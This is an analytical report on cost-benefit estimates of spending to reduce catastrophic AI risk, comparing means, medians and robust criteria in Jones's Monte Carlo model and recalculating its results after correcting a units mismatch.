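# Means, medians and robust criteria in cost-benefit estimates of catastrophic AI risk

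## Cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophe and the meaning of deep uncertainty

Cost-benefit analysis compares what a policy costs with what people would pay for its results. Governments use it to set pollution limits and to decide which roads to make safer. Some economists now use it to work out how much a country should spend to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, which could be as severe as human extinction. This could happen if someone used AI to make a weapon or if nobody could control the AI system itself.

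Estimates of how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk differ widely, even within a single model. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models an economy that faces a one-time risk of extinction. The best yearly budget is 15.8% of GDP with every input at its central value, 8.1% on average over ten million random draws of the inputs, and zero in about a third of those draws. These results come from the same equations and differ because of how the analyst combines uncertain inputs.

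### The parts of an estimate

A cost-benefit estimate of spending to prevent AI catastrophe needs five inputs. The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe over the period studied if nobody spends anything extra to prevent it. The mitigable share is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, which is below one if spending cannot block every route to catastrophe. The effectiveness of spending is how fast the mitigable risk falls as spending rises. The value of survival is the amount of money that a given reduction in the chance of death is worth. The cost of spending is the consumption people give up to fund it.

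Jones joins the first three in one formula. Write δ₀ for the baseline risk, φ for the mitigable share and α for effectiveness. The risk that remains after spending x is then

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The exponential term gives spending diminishing returns. Suppose the baseline risk is 1%, half of it can be mitigated, and spending a year of GDP would remove half of the mitigable part. One year of GDP then lowers the risk to 0.75%, a second lowers it to about 0.63%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%. At the best budget, the last dollar reduces risk by an amount worth one dollar. If even the first dollar achieves less than that, the best budget is zero.

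The cost of safety spending is also nonlinear, because losing a dollar matters more to people when they have less left. Under Jones's assumptions, once safety spending takes a tenth of income, losing another dollar reduces welfare about 23% more than losing the first dollar did.

A cost-benefit analysis can also use units other than money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its systems more capable. The cost is the service that customers lose. The regulator minimises the hazard of catastrophe within a fixed budget of lost services, so the analysis needs no price on survival. Gan's baseline risks are far above 1%. When safety work draws early and heavily on customers' computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from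 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The threshold that decides whether customers or capability research should supply the computing power is the same in both cases, so a regulator could settle that question without first agreeing on the baseline risk, but would still need to agree on it to set the size of the budget.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists usually put a monetary value on lower risks of death by using the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group can expect one fewer death and would pay a total of $10 million for it. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

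If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death from AI is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. US GDP per person is about $86,000, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Removing a 1% risk is therefore worth more than a year of national income, even without counting future generations. This is why the recommended budgets can be so large without extreme assumptions about the probability of catastrophe.

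The $10 million is a round figure, and more recent ones are higher. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, which would raise the $100,000 to $142,000. Valuing years of life gives a similar result. Solum's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) reports new estimates by the economist Kip Viscusi of $600,000 to $800,000 per year of life at a 3% interest rate. Discounted at that rate, forty remaining years are equivalent to about 23, so a middle-aged life is valued at about $14 million to $18.5 million.

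A bigger doubt is whether the figure applies to AI catastrophe at all. Agencies use it for small risks to individuals, and EPA's rules typically cut the chance of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk taken all at once is ten times that, although the same risk spread evenly over a decade would be at the top of the range. Hammitt examined the same problem for the pandemic in *Valuing COVID-19 Mortality Risk*. The standard figure describes what people pay for marginal changes in risk, so it may be too high for large ones, and lost income should lower it further. But people plausibly pay more to avoid risks that are dreaded, catastrophic and ambiguous. AI catastrophe has all these features, so some corrections would lower the figure and others would raise it.

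The $100,000 also gives a quick check on any proposed budget. Spread over ten years, it comes to $10,000 a year, or about 12% of GDP per person, which at this valuation is the most a country should pay to eliminate a 1% risk. Jones's central run fails this check, because spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost roughly $136,000 per person and cut the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000. The most likely cause is a mismatch of units, because the model values survival in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period. Putting both in the same units would lower the budgets sharply. Jones's figures are therefore better evidence of how much the results depend on how the inputs are combined than of what any government should spend.

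### Current spending on AI safety

Actual spending is far below any of these figures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of philanthropic funders last updated on 1 November 2026, lists entries totalling about $0.57 billion given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These totals are rough. Many entries are best guesses, some grants appear twice because one funder gives through another, and more than half of the 2026 total is a $1 billion allocation by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, to catastrophic risks that may not all come from AI. The totals also exclude safety spending by AI companies and governments, which could be substantial.

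For comparison, Gilson puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion. The philanthropy expected in 2026 is about 0.006% of GDP. Companies and governments cannot plausibly fill the gap to 1%, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts all US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. Even a recommendation of 0.1% of GDP would be about seventeen times that philanthropic total. So the choice between a mean and a median changes the direction of policy only if one of them is at or very near zero, and otherwise changes the size of the policy response.

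### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight separated risk, where one can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Later writers on decisions divided uncertainty further, into ambiguity and deep uncertainty. If an urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, a bet on red is a risk. If it holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black, the bettor faces ambiguity, knowing how the bet works but not the odds. Daniel Ellsberg made this second kind of urn famous in 1961 by observing that many people avoid betting on it. Under deep uncertainty, people disagree about how the bet works. They may dispute how many urns there are, whether a draw changes what is left inside, or whether colour decides the payoff.

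RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives the usual definition, that deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that relates the main forces in a system, the probabilities of its variables, or how to value the outcomes. The model and the probabilities matter most for AI budgets, though values also matter in deciding how much weight to give unborn people. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel likewise argue that ordinary probability cannot treat doubt about a model's structure or disagreement among experts about probabilities, and that these are the more important and harder kinds of uncertainty.

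The five inputs to an AI estimate do not all sit on the same side of that line.

| Input | Where the number comes from | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the money spent | National accounts, plus an assumption about how quickly the sacrifice grows | Mostly risk |
| Value of survival | Studies of wages and safety choices, all for small risks | Close to risk for small changes; ambiguity for a catastrophe; disagreement about values once future people count |
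| Baseline risk | Expert judgement | Ambiguity among experts who share a model; deep uncertainty among those who do not |
| Mitigable share | Assumption | Deep uncertainty |
| Effectiveness of spending | Assumption | Deep uncertainty |

The value of a statistical life is the best measured of these, but estimates of it still vary widely. EPA's 1983 guidance gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars, and the agency's later default rests on 26 separate studies. Because there are studies to examine, analysts can argue about the wage data, and a better sample can narrow the range.

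Nothing similar exists for the mitigable share or the effectiveness of spending. There is no record of averted AI catastrophes from which to estimate the effect of an extra billion dollars. Jones lets the mitigable share take any value from 0 to 1, which are its logical limits. The exponential curve is a further assumption, and a different curve would give different budgets from the same inputs.

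Baseline risk is the intermediate case, because experts do supply probabilities, but these differ by large factors. The experts also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, so this is more than ambiguity about one number. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, and report that people in the field dispute both the structure of the catastrophe scenarios and the values of the key parameters. They contrast this with nuclear power, where engineers can list the ways a reactor fails, attach a probability to each step and multiply the probabilities. A general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and has no such list. European rules call for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the rules do not define it and the field has no consensus on what it is.

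One response to poor numbers is to leave them out. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its clean-air rules prevent because it considered its earlier valuations too uncertain, Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Robinson objects in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that leaving a benefit out of the comparison amounts to valuing it at zero. One of the agency's large rules on fine particles had a central cost estimate of about $590 million for 2032 against benefits of over $22 billion, and zero was the least believable value for those benefits. The same objection applies to AI, since a government that declines to estimate the gain from safety spending must still decide how much to spend. Robinson's case is easier to make, though, because the health effects of particles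 have decades of data behind them, while it is quite believable that a given AI safety programme would have no effect.

### Mean, median and Monte Carlo sampling

Analysts who do want to estimate usually use Monte Carlo sampling. They choose a range for each input, draw one value at random from each range, solve the model for the best budget, record it, and repeat. Jones did this ten million times. Suppose five runs give best budgets of 0, 0, 2, 6 and 32% of GDP.

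The mean is the sum divided by five, which is 8%. The median is the middle value, 2%. A percentile generalises the median. The 80th percentile here is 6%, because four of the five results are at or below it. The mean is four times the median and exceeds four of the five results because of the one large value. If that value were 62% instead of 32%, the mean would rise to 14% and the median would stay at 2%. In a central run, the analyst sets every input at its central value and solves the model once. Because the inputs multiply one another and the budget cannot fall below zero, the result need not match either the mean or the median of the sampled budgets.

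The ranges deserve as much attention as the averages. Jones draws the baseline risk uniformly from 0% to 2%, which treats 0.1% and 1.9% as equally likely and 5% as impossible. Jones chose that range to be conservative, and no frequency data support it. Sampling this way treats deep uncertainty as risk by assuming a probability distribution. More draws make the average more precise but add no evidence for the range.

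Economists and decision theorists disagree about what to do with such a list of results. Some would act on the mean, choosing the budget with the highest expected welfare and weighting unlikely cases by their probability and stakes, even if those cases determine the choice. Others would act on the median or another central estimate, because the mean can depend on a few extreme draws that no one can check against evidence. Supporters of robust criteria would not trust any single set of probabilities and would look for a budget that does acceptably well across many models and many sets of probabilities.

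In the five-run example, the median can be read directly from the list. The list is not enough to identify the budget with the highest expected welfare or a robust budget, because both depend on how each candidate budget would perform under all five sets of inputs, including those for which another budget would be best.

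## How sampling changes the recommended spending: the Jones model

The model that Jones built contains a single decision. A representative person has an income y, spends x of it on making AI safer and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it does not. The probability that it does is δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

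u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, from consuming c, and V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if they survive. The factor β discounts V because it comes later. The main version of the model is selfish, meaning that it gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

The best x satisfies the first-order condition, which puts into symbols the rule that the last dollar spent should bring in exactly one dollar:

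u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one unit less. The right side is the reduction in risk from spending that unit on mitigation, multiplied by the value of surviving.

Jones first turns this condition into a rough check. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then s/(1 − s) equals the product of the risk's elasticity (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%), the risk itself, and the value of a life in years of consumption. He takes 0.01 as a plausible lower bound for the elasticity and 1% for the risk. At the 2023 US average of $56,000 of consumption per person, a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. This gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile. But the elasticity is a guess, and both it and the risk change as spending rises, so an exact answer requires a formula for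 the risk.

### The risk function and its inputs

The formula is the one given earlier, with population written out:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

N is the number of people who each spend x. Jones sets both N and income to 1, so x is also the share of income spent. He uses a standard utility function in which the marginal value of consumption c is 1/c².

The effectiveness parameter α has no natural scale. The paper sets it using ξ, the fraction of the mitigable risk that would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on safety. The period lasts T years and income over the whole period is 1, so one year's GDP is x = 1/T. Requiring that amount to remove the fraction ξ gives αN = −T ln(1 − ξ). With ξ at one half and T at ten years, αN is 6.93. This step also fixes x = 1 as ten years of income, which causes the units problem described below.

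The $10 million value of life is for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. The catastrophe comes ten years from now, when that person has 30 years left, so the paper uses $7.5 million, or 135 years of consumption. Discounting at 1% a year for ten years reduces this to 122 years of consumption.

The table lists the inputs that vary and, for each one, the best yearly budget when that input changes and the others stay at their central values.

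| Input | Central value | Sampled range | Budget at a lower value | Budget at a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% | 8.3% of GDP (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Mitigable share, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 5.9% (at 0.2) | 20.8% (at 0.8) |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 | 7.2% (at 0.2) | 12.5% (at 0.8) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
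| Years until the risk comes due, T | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |

All the ranges are sampled uniformly. The range for effectiveness has the least evidence behind it. As Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

### The central run

Putting the formula for risk into the first-order condition gives

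e^(αNx) = αNφδ₀ × βV × (1 − x)²

where βV is now the 122 years of consumption. At the central values the right side is 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 × (1 − x)², or 4.23(1 − x)². The left side starts at 1 and rises with x, while the right side starts at 4.23 and falls. They meet at x = 15.8%, where both are close to 3. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year removes two thirds of the mitigable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

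The 4.23 is the return on the first dollar spent in the published model, as a multiple of its cost. When this return is below 1, the best budget is zero. Cutting the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers the return to 0.42, and cutting the mitigable share from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers it to 0.85. Neither change is extreme given the ranges in the table, which is why the best budget is zero in so many of the random draws, even though it is above 5% in every case in the table.

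### The Covid comparison

Jones motivates these large numbers by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The pandemic killed about 0.3% of those it threatened, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity while responding to it. If the risk from AI is at least 0.3%, a similar sacrifice looks reasonable. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%.

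The paper warns against relying on the analogy, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. The pandemic's short length matters more than the paper suggests, because the 4% was a share of roughly one year's GDP. Spread over a decade, the same sacrifice is 0.4% a year, about a fortieth of the spending recommended in the central run.

Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on the paper, accepts its main message that society should invest significantly against AI risk but doubts its Covid benchmark. She objects in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that people who stayed home during Covid mostly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. In contrast, a country that lowers the risk of extinction benefits every country, including those that paid nothing.

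Asteroid defence is closer to the AI case, and spending per expected life saved has been much lower there. By Chevalier's rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion over a decade to cut the chance of a devastating strike on the country by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people at risk, that comes to about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in the AI model. Actual spending on asteroids may be too low, but the difference still counts against using observed spending on one disaster to justify a budget for another, because the result depends so heavily on which disaster is chosen.

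### Ten million draws

The ten million draws vary all five inputs at once. The mean of the best budgets is 8.1% of GDP, which is the source of the "slightly more than 8%" that Gilson reported. The best budget is zero in 33.1% of the draws, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and positive but below 1% in the remaining 1.8%.

The median recommended spending is 6.4% of GDP. The paper doesn't state this, but its histogram marks 6.4% beside a label reading 50%, without explaining either. Recalculating from the formula and the ranges reproduces the 33.1% share of zeros and puts half of the draws at or below 6.4%.

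Two variants raise the recommended spending. The first adds a modest concern for the future by counting one later generation, as large as the present population, and valuing each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Mean spending rises to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of draws with zero spending falls to 15.0%. The second gives no weight to future generations but lets the baseline risk range from 0 to 10%, which produces a mean of 20.7%, with 12.8% of draws at zero. The medians marked on the histograms are 16.9% for the first variant and 18.9% for the second. In each variant, the optimal spending is 1% of GDP or more in at least 84% of draws.

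### The average of optima and the optimum under uncertainty

Each of the ten million budgets would be optimal if its draw of the inputs were the true one. Their mean is the amount a government would spend, on average, if it could learn the true inputs before choosing. A government that has to choose now needs the optimum under uncertainty, which is the single budget with the highest expected welfare across all the draws.

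Averaging the optimal budgets can give a different answer from choosing one budget under uncertainty. Suppose the baseline risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, and every other parameter is at its central value. The best budget is 23.2% of GDP if the risk is 2% and nothing if it is zero, so the average of the optima is 11.6%. But someone who must choose before finding out faces an expected risk of 1%, for which the best budget is 15.8%. A country that spent the average would spend about a quarter too little by the model's standard.

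The example works because expected welfare depends on the baseline risk only through its mean. A 50% chance of a 2% risk causes as many expected deaths as a certain 1% risk. The same holds for the mitigable share and the value of life, because all three multiply the benefit and are drawn independently. The spread of these inputs has a large effect on the average of optima but none on the optimum under uncertainty.

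Jones does not report the optimum under uncertainty for the sampled ranges, but the paper's formulas are enough to find it. The budget x has to satisfy

(1 − x)^(−2) = E[αNφδ₀ × βV × e^(−αNx)]

where E stands for the average over all draws. The mitigable share, the baseline risk and the value of life enter through their means, 0.5 × 1% × 180 = 0.9. What remains is an average over effectiveness and the length of the period. For a given T, averaging αNe^(−αNx) over the range of ξ gives T/(0.99(1 + Tx)²), to within 1% at the budgets that matter here. Multiplying by (40 − T)/40 for the years of life already gone, and by 0.99^T for discounting, leaves one average over T to do numerically. At x = 10.6% the left side is 1.251 and the right side is 1.255. At 10.7% they are 1.254 and 1.242. The optimum under uncertainty is therefore 10.6% of GDP.

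That is 2.5 points above the published average. Since 1% of US GDP is about $310 billion, the difference is about $775 billion a year, and it comes entirely from using the same draws to answer a different question. The next table repeats the calculation for the two variants. The averages and medians come from the paper. The last column is new to this report, and so is the central run for the higher range of risk, which uses a baseline risk of 5%.

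| Published formula | Central run | Average of optima | Median | Optimum under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, baseline risk 0 to 2% | 15.8% | 8.1% | 6.4% | 10.6% |
| One future generation, baseline risk 0 to 2% | 29.5% | 18.4% | 16.9% | 24.1% |
| Selfish, baseline risk 0 to 10% | 32.6% | 20.7% | 18.9% | 27.3% |

The order is the same in every row. Climate economists have found the same gap between the average of the best policies and the single policy chosen under uncertainty.

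### Why the four numbers differ

Most of the gap between the central run and the average of optima comes from diminishing returns. Valuing a life at $15 million instead of $10 million raises the budget by 4.4 points, while valuing it at $5 million lowers it by 7.5. The two budgets average 14.3%, less than the 15.8% at the middle value. Effectiveness is a more extreme case, because the budget falls whether effectiveness is higher or lower than its central value. Money is hardly worth spending when it does little, and a smaller budget is enough when it does a lot. With ξ at 0.8, spending 12.5% of GDP already removes 87% of the mitigable risk. The budgets for low and high effectiveness average less than 10%.

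The floor at zero has the opposite effect. In a draw where the first dollar returns half its cost, the equation without a floor would call for a negative budget, which would mean being paid to make AI more dangerous. The model records zero instead. This limits how far bad draws can lower the average, but good draws can still raise it a lot. The floor also loses information, because a draw in which safety spending returns almost its full cost and a draw in which it does nothing both enter the average as zero.

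The median is even lower because the inputs are multiplied together. If two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each has a median of 0.5, and the product of the medians is 0.25. The mean of their product is also 0.25, but its median is only about 0.19, because the product is large only when both numbers are large. The baseline risk and the mitigable share in the AI model behave the same way. The mitigable risk is 0.5% in the central run but about 0.37% in the median draw, before accounting for effectiveness and the value of life.

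The optimal budget under uncertainty is lower than in the central run only because effectiveness and the length of the period are uncertain. Letting effectiveness alone vary lowers the budget from 15.8% to 11.9% of GDP, and the range of periods accounts for the rest of the drop. If safety spending is highly effective, the first few percent of GDP achieves most of the possible risk reduction, and if it is nearly useless, no budget achieves much. In both cases, the fifteenth percent of GDP reduces risk less than it does at the central value of effectiveness.

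In this model, a central run overstates what an expected-welfare maximiser should spend, and the published average understates it. The average is too low only when diminishing returns outweigh the floor, which may not hold once the units are corrected.

### Years and decades in the same equation

In the central run, the spending exceeds the value of the risk reduction in the model's own terms, as it did in the earlier comparison in dollars. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption, while the cut in risk is worth 0.0033 × 122, or about 0.41 years. Even eliminating the entire mitigable risk of half a percentage point would be worth only 0.61 years, or 6.1% of income a year for a decade.

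The formula measures consumption and the value of life in different units. The model sets income over the whole ten-year period to 1, so one unit of consumption is ten years' worth. A $10 million life should therefore be worth 18 units, but the calibration uses 180, which in effect values a life at 1,800 years of consumption, or about $100 million. This overstates the value of life by a factor equal to the number of years in the period, which ranges from 5 to 20 across the Monte Carlo draws.

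The published return of 4.23 does not hold even if x is read as a share of a single year's income. Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 describe x as a one-time investment, and on that reading the cost and the value of life are both in years, as they should be. But a full year's GDP is then x = 1 instead of x = 1/T, so αN drops from 6.93 to 0.69 and the first dollar returns 0.69 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 = 0.42 of its cost. Getting 4.23 requires counting ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year in the cost.

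A better defence would be that $100 million is closer to the true value of a life, because AI may make the future much richer and longer and most people care about their descendants. But the paper says it uses the conventional $10 million and ignores both considerations to be conservative. The U.S. Department of Transportation's more recent figure of $14.2 million would raise the return on the first dollar only to about 0.6.

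The paper's rule of thumb handles the units correctly. It spreads the value of removing a 1% risk over the two decades in which the catastrophe could occur, which gives about 5% of GDP a year. Jones (2026) repeats the rule in the February 2026 slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and calls the intuition correct but incomplete, because it ignores how effective the spending is. Accounting for effectiveness can only lower the figure, yet the full model raises it to 15.8% for a ten-year period in which spending cannot remove half the risk.

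The mismatch may be left over from the Covid work. The pandemic was short, and when a model's period lasts about a year, consumption per period and consumption per year are the same. They differ when the period is ten years.

Jones has not corrected or defended this step in later versions of the argument. The draft he circulated in January 2025 already had the same formulas and central run, and the August 2025 slides give the same Monte Carlo results. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified for most of the scenarios and inputs considered.

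The discussants did not raise it either. Chevalier divides the total cost of asteroid defence over the decade by the expected number of lives saved, which is consistent, but does not do the same for the AI budgets. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York came close in slides titled *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari). He rewrites the first-order condition in dollars and calculates that an elasticity of 0.01 would justify spending about $1,000 per person. He puts two question marks over that step, then compares the result with the central run's 16% of $86,000, which is nearly $14,000. Much of the gap comes from the central run's higher elasticity of 0.275. But when the condition is written in dollars, x must be everything a person pays over the whole period, which at the central budget is ten times that $14,000.

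### The results in consistent units

The fix is to count the cost of spending in years as well, which multiplies the left side of the first-order condition by T. Nothing else in the model has to change. All figures in this table are new calculations, and the averages of optima are approximate.

| Consistent units | Central run | Average of optima | Median | Optimum under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
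| Selfish, baseline risk 0 to 2% | 0 | about 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| One future generation, baseline risk 0 to 2% | 4.9% | about 3% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Selfish, baseline risk 0 to 10% | 8.3% | about 4% | close to 0 | 4.3% |

In the main case, the first dollar now returns 42 cents at the central values and 49 cents on average over the draws, so the central run and the optimum under uncertainty are both zero, meaning no spending beyond what the country already spends. The average of optima, which was too low with the original units, is now too high. It stays positive, at about 0.5% of GDP, because roughly 15% of the draws still justify some spending and the floor keeps the optima in the other 85% from being negative. The published method would therefore recommend a budget of around $155 billion a year that loses money in expectation from the first dollar.

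The recommendation of zero spending is not robust, however, because it depends on a baseline risk that Jones deliberately set low. At the central values of the other inputs, safety spending becomes worthwhile once the baseline risk exceeds about 2.4%. Over the sampled ranges, the mean baseline risk would have to exceed about 2%, which is impossible when the range is 0 to 2%. The paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With even the lower estimate, the corrected model would likely recommend a large budget. It would likely do the same if just one future generation were given weight.

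These thresholds also apply to the more modest proposal in Jones's recent talks, that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, is easy to justify. Spending that little moves only slightly along the risk curve, so every dollar returns nearly as much as the first. The proposal returns about 42 cents per dollar if the baseline risk is 1% and about $2.10 if it is 5%, so it is easy to justify to people who already think the risk is several percent.

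The model also has a smaller mismatch, because it treats consumption and GDP as the same quantity. It divides the value of life by $56,000 of consumption but states the budget as a share of GDP, which is about $86,000 per person. Using GDP for both lowers the return on the first dollar to about 0.27 at the central values and raises the break-even baseline risk from 2.4% to about 3.6%. In the case with risks of up to 10%, the same change lowers optimal spending under uncertainty from 4.3% of GDP to about 2%.

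The choice of summary matters most in that higher-risk case. Before the GDP adjustment, the average of optima and the optimum under uncertainty are both roughly 4% of GDP, or more than $1.2 trillion a year. About half of the draws give an optimum of zero, so the median is practically zero too. A government that acts on expected welfare would start one of the largest public programmes in the country's history, but it would add almost nothing to its current spending if it acted on the median draw instead.

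## The case for acting on the mean

A government that acts on the mean chooses the budget with the highest expected welfare, which is about 4% of GDP in the higher-risk version of the corrected Jones model. Defenders of this choice have to explain why a government should spend so much on a programme that is about as likely as not to be a waste.

### The axioms of expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They treat each option as a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes and their probabilities, and make four assumptions about how a person ranks lotteries:

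- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a 70% chance of A to a 70% chance of B when the other 30% brings the same result either way.

Anyone who satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries as if they had given each outcome a number, its utility, and preferred the lottery with the highest average utility. This already allows for caution, because the average is over utility, not money. In Jones's model, for example, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

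Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a casino. Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a person knows what each act would lead to in each possible state of the world but is given no probabilities for those states. His main axiom, the sure-thing principle, is that states in which two acts have the same result should not affect the choice between them. From this and further axioms, he proved that a person's choices reveal a probability for every state and a utility for every outcome. Someone who would rather bet on a serious AI accident this year than on a die landing on six is treating the accident as more likely than one in six. On this view, a government facing deep uncertainty should still use probabilities, because any budget it sets is a bet on how likely a catastrophe is.

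People who break these rules can lose money for certain. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge them a dollar for each swap until they hold what they started with and are $3 poorer. People with inconsistent probabilities can lose money in a similar way. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3% and the chance of no catastrophe at 98% would pay $3 for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens and $98 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $101 and always pay $100.

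Ranking options by their median result breaks independence, and the loss is less obvious. Suppose programme A has a 60% chance of saving ten lives and otherwise saves none, while programme B saves five for certain. A has the higher median, ten lives against five. If there is also a 30% chance that parliament cancels whichever programme an official picks, A has only a 42% chance of saving anyone, so its median drops to zero while B's stays at five. An official who holds A and ranks by medians would pay a small fee to swap it for B before the vote. If the programme survives the vote, the official would pay again to swap back. Either way, the official ends up with the same result as if they had kept A, but has paid at least one fee. Someone who ranked by the mean would prefer A both before the vote (4.2 lives to 3.5) and after it if the programme survives (6 to 5).

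The argument is weaker against people who can commit to a plan, because an official who sticks to one never pays the second fee. Traeger (2021) notes in *Uncertainty in the Analytic Climate Economy* that economists often consider the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms desirable for policy, but that some climate modelers now drop them to include a preference for robustness. The bigger limitation is that the axioms do not determine which probabilities to use. Someone who samples the baseline risk from 0 to 2% and someone who samples it from 0 to 10% can both satisfy the axioms, but in the corrected AI model the first would spend nothing and the second would spend 4.3% of GDP.

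### Rare cases and public spending

A more practical argument for the mean is that prevention does most of its good in unlikely cases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is 5% or less. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in any given year, are extremely unlikely by that definition. He finds that the tail accounts for around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change.

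The AI model has the same feature in a milder form. Across Jones's draws of the baseline risk and the mitigable share, the highest fifth account for half of the expected risk that spending could remove, and the lowest half account for only 15%. A government that planned for a typical draw would leave out most of the risk it could reduce.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports large spending to prevent global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying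 in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, which they expect to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the range that the U.S. Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if future generations are given no weight. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life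 and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

This is entirely an argument from the mean. If the package prevents a catastrophe in one case out of 1,000, the median number of catastrophes prevented is zero. Governments routinely accept such odds for individuals, since a guard rail will probably never save any particular driver. But a country with thousands of guard rails saves close to the expected number of lives, whereas it faces an AI catastrophe only once. Supporters of the mean therefore can't rely on outcomes averaging out, except to the extent that a government faces many separate catastrophic risks. They have to rely on the axioms, which also apply to single choices.

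The argument also supports less AI spending than the headline figure suggests. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest is for protection against pandemics. At the cautious valuation, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which is easy to believe. But that is $1 billion a year, and philanthropists alone expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, although some of that may go to other risks. Justifying several percent of GDP requires evidence about how much the additional money would achieve.

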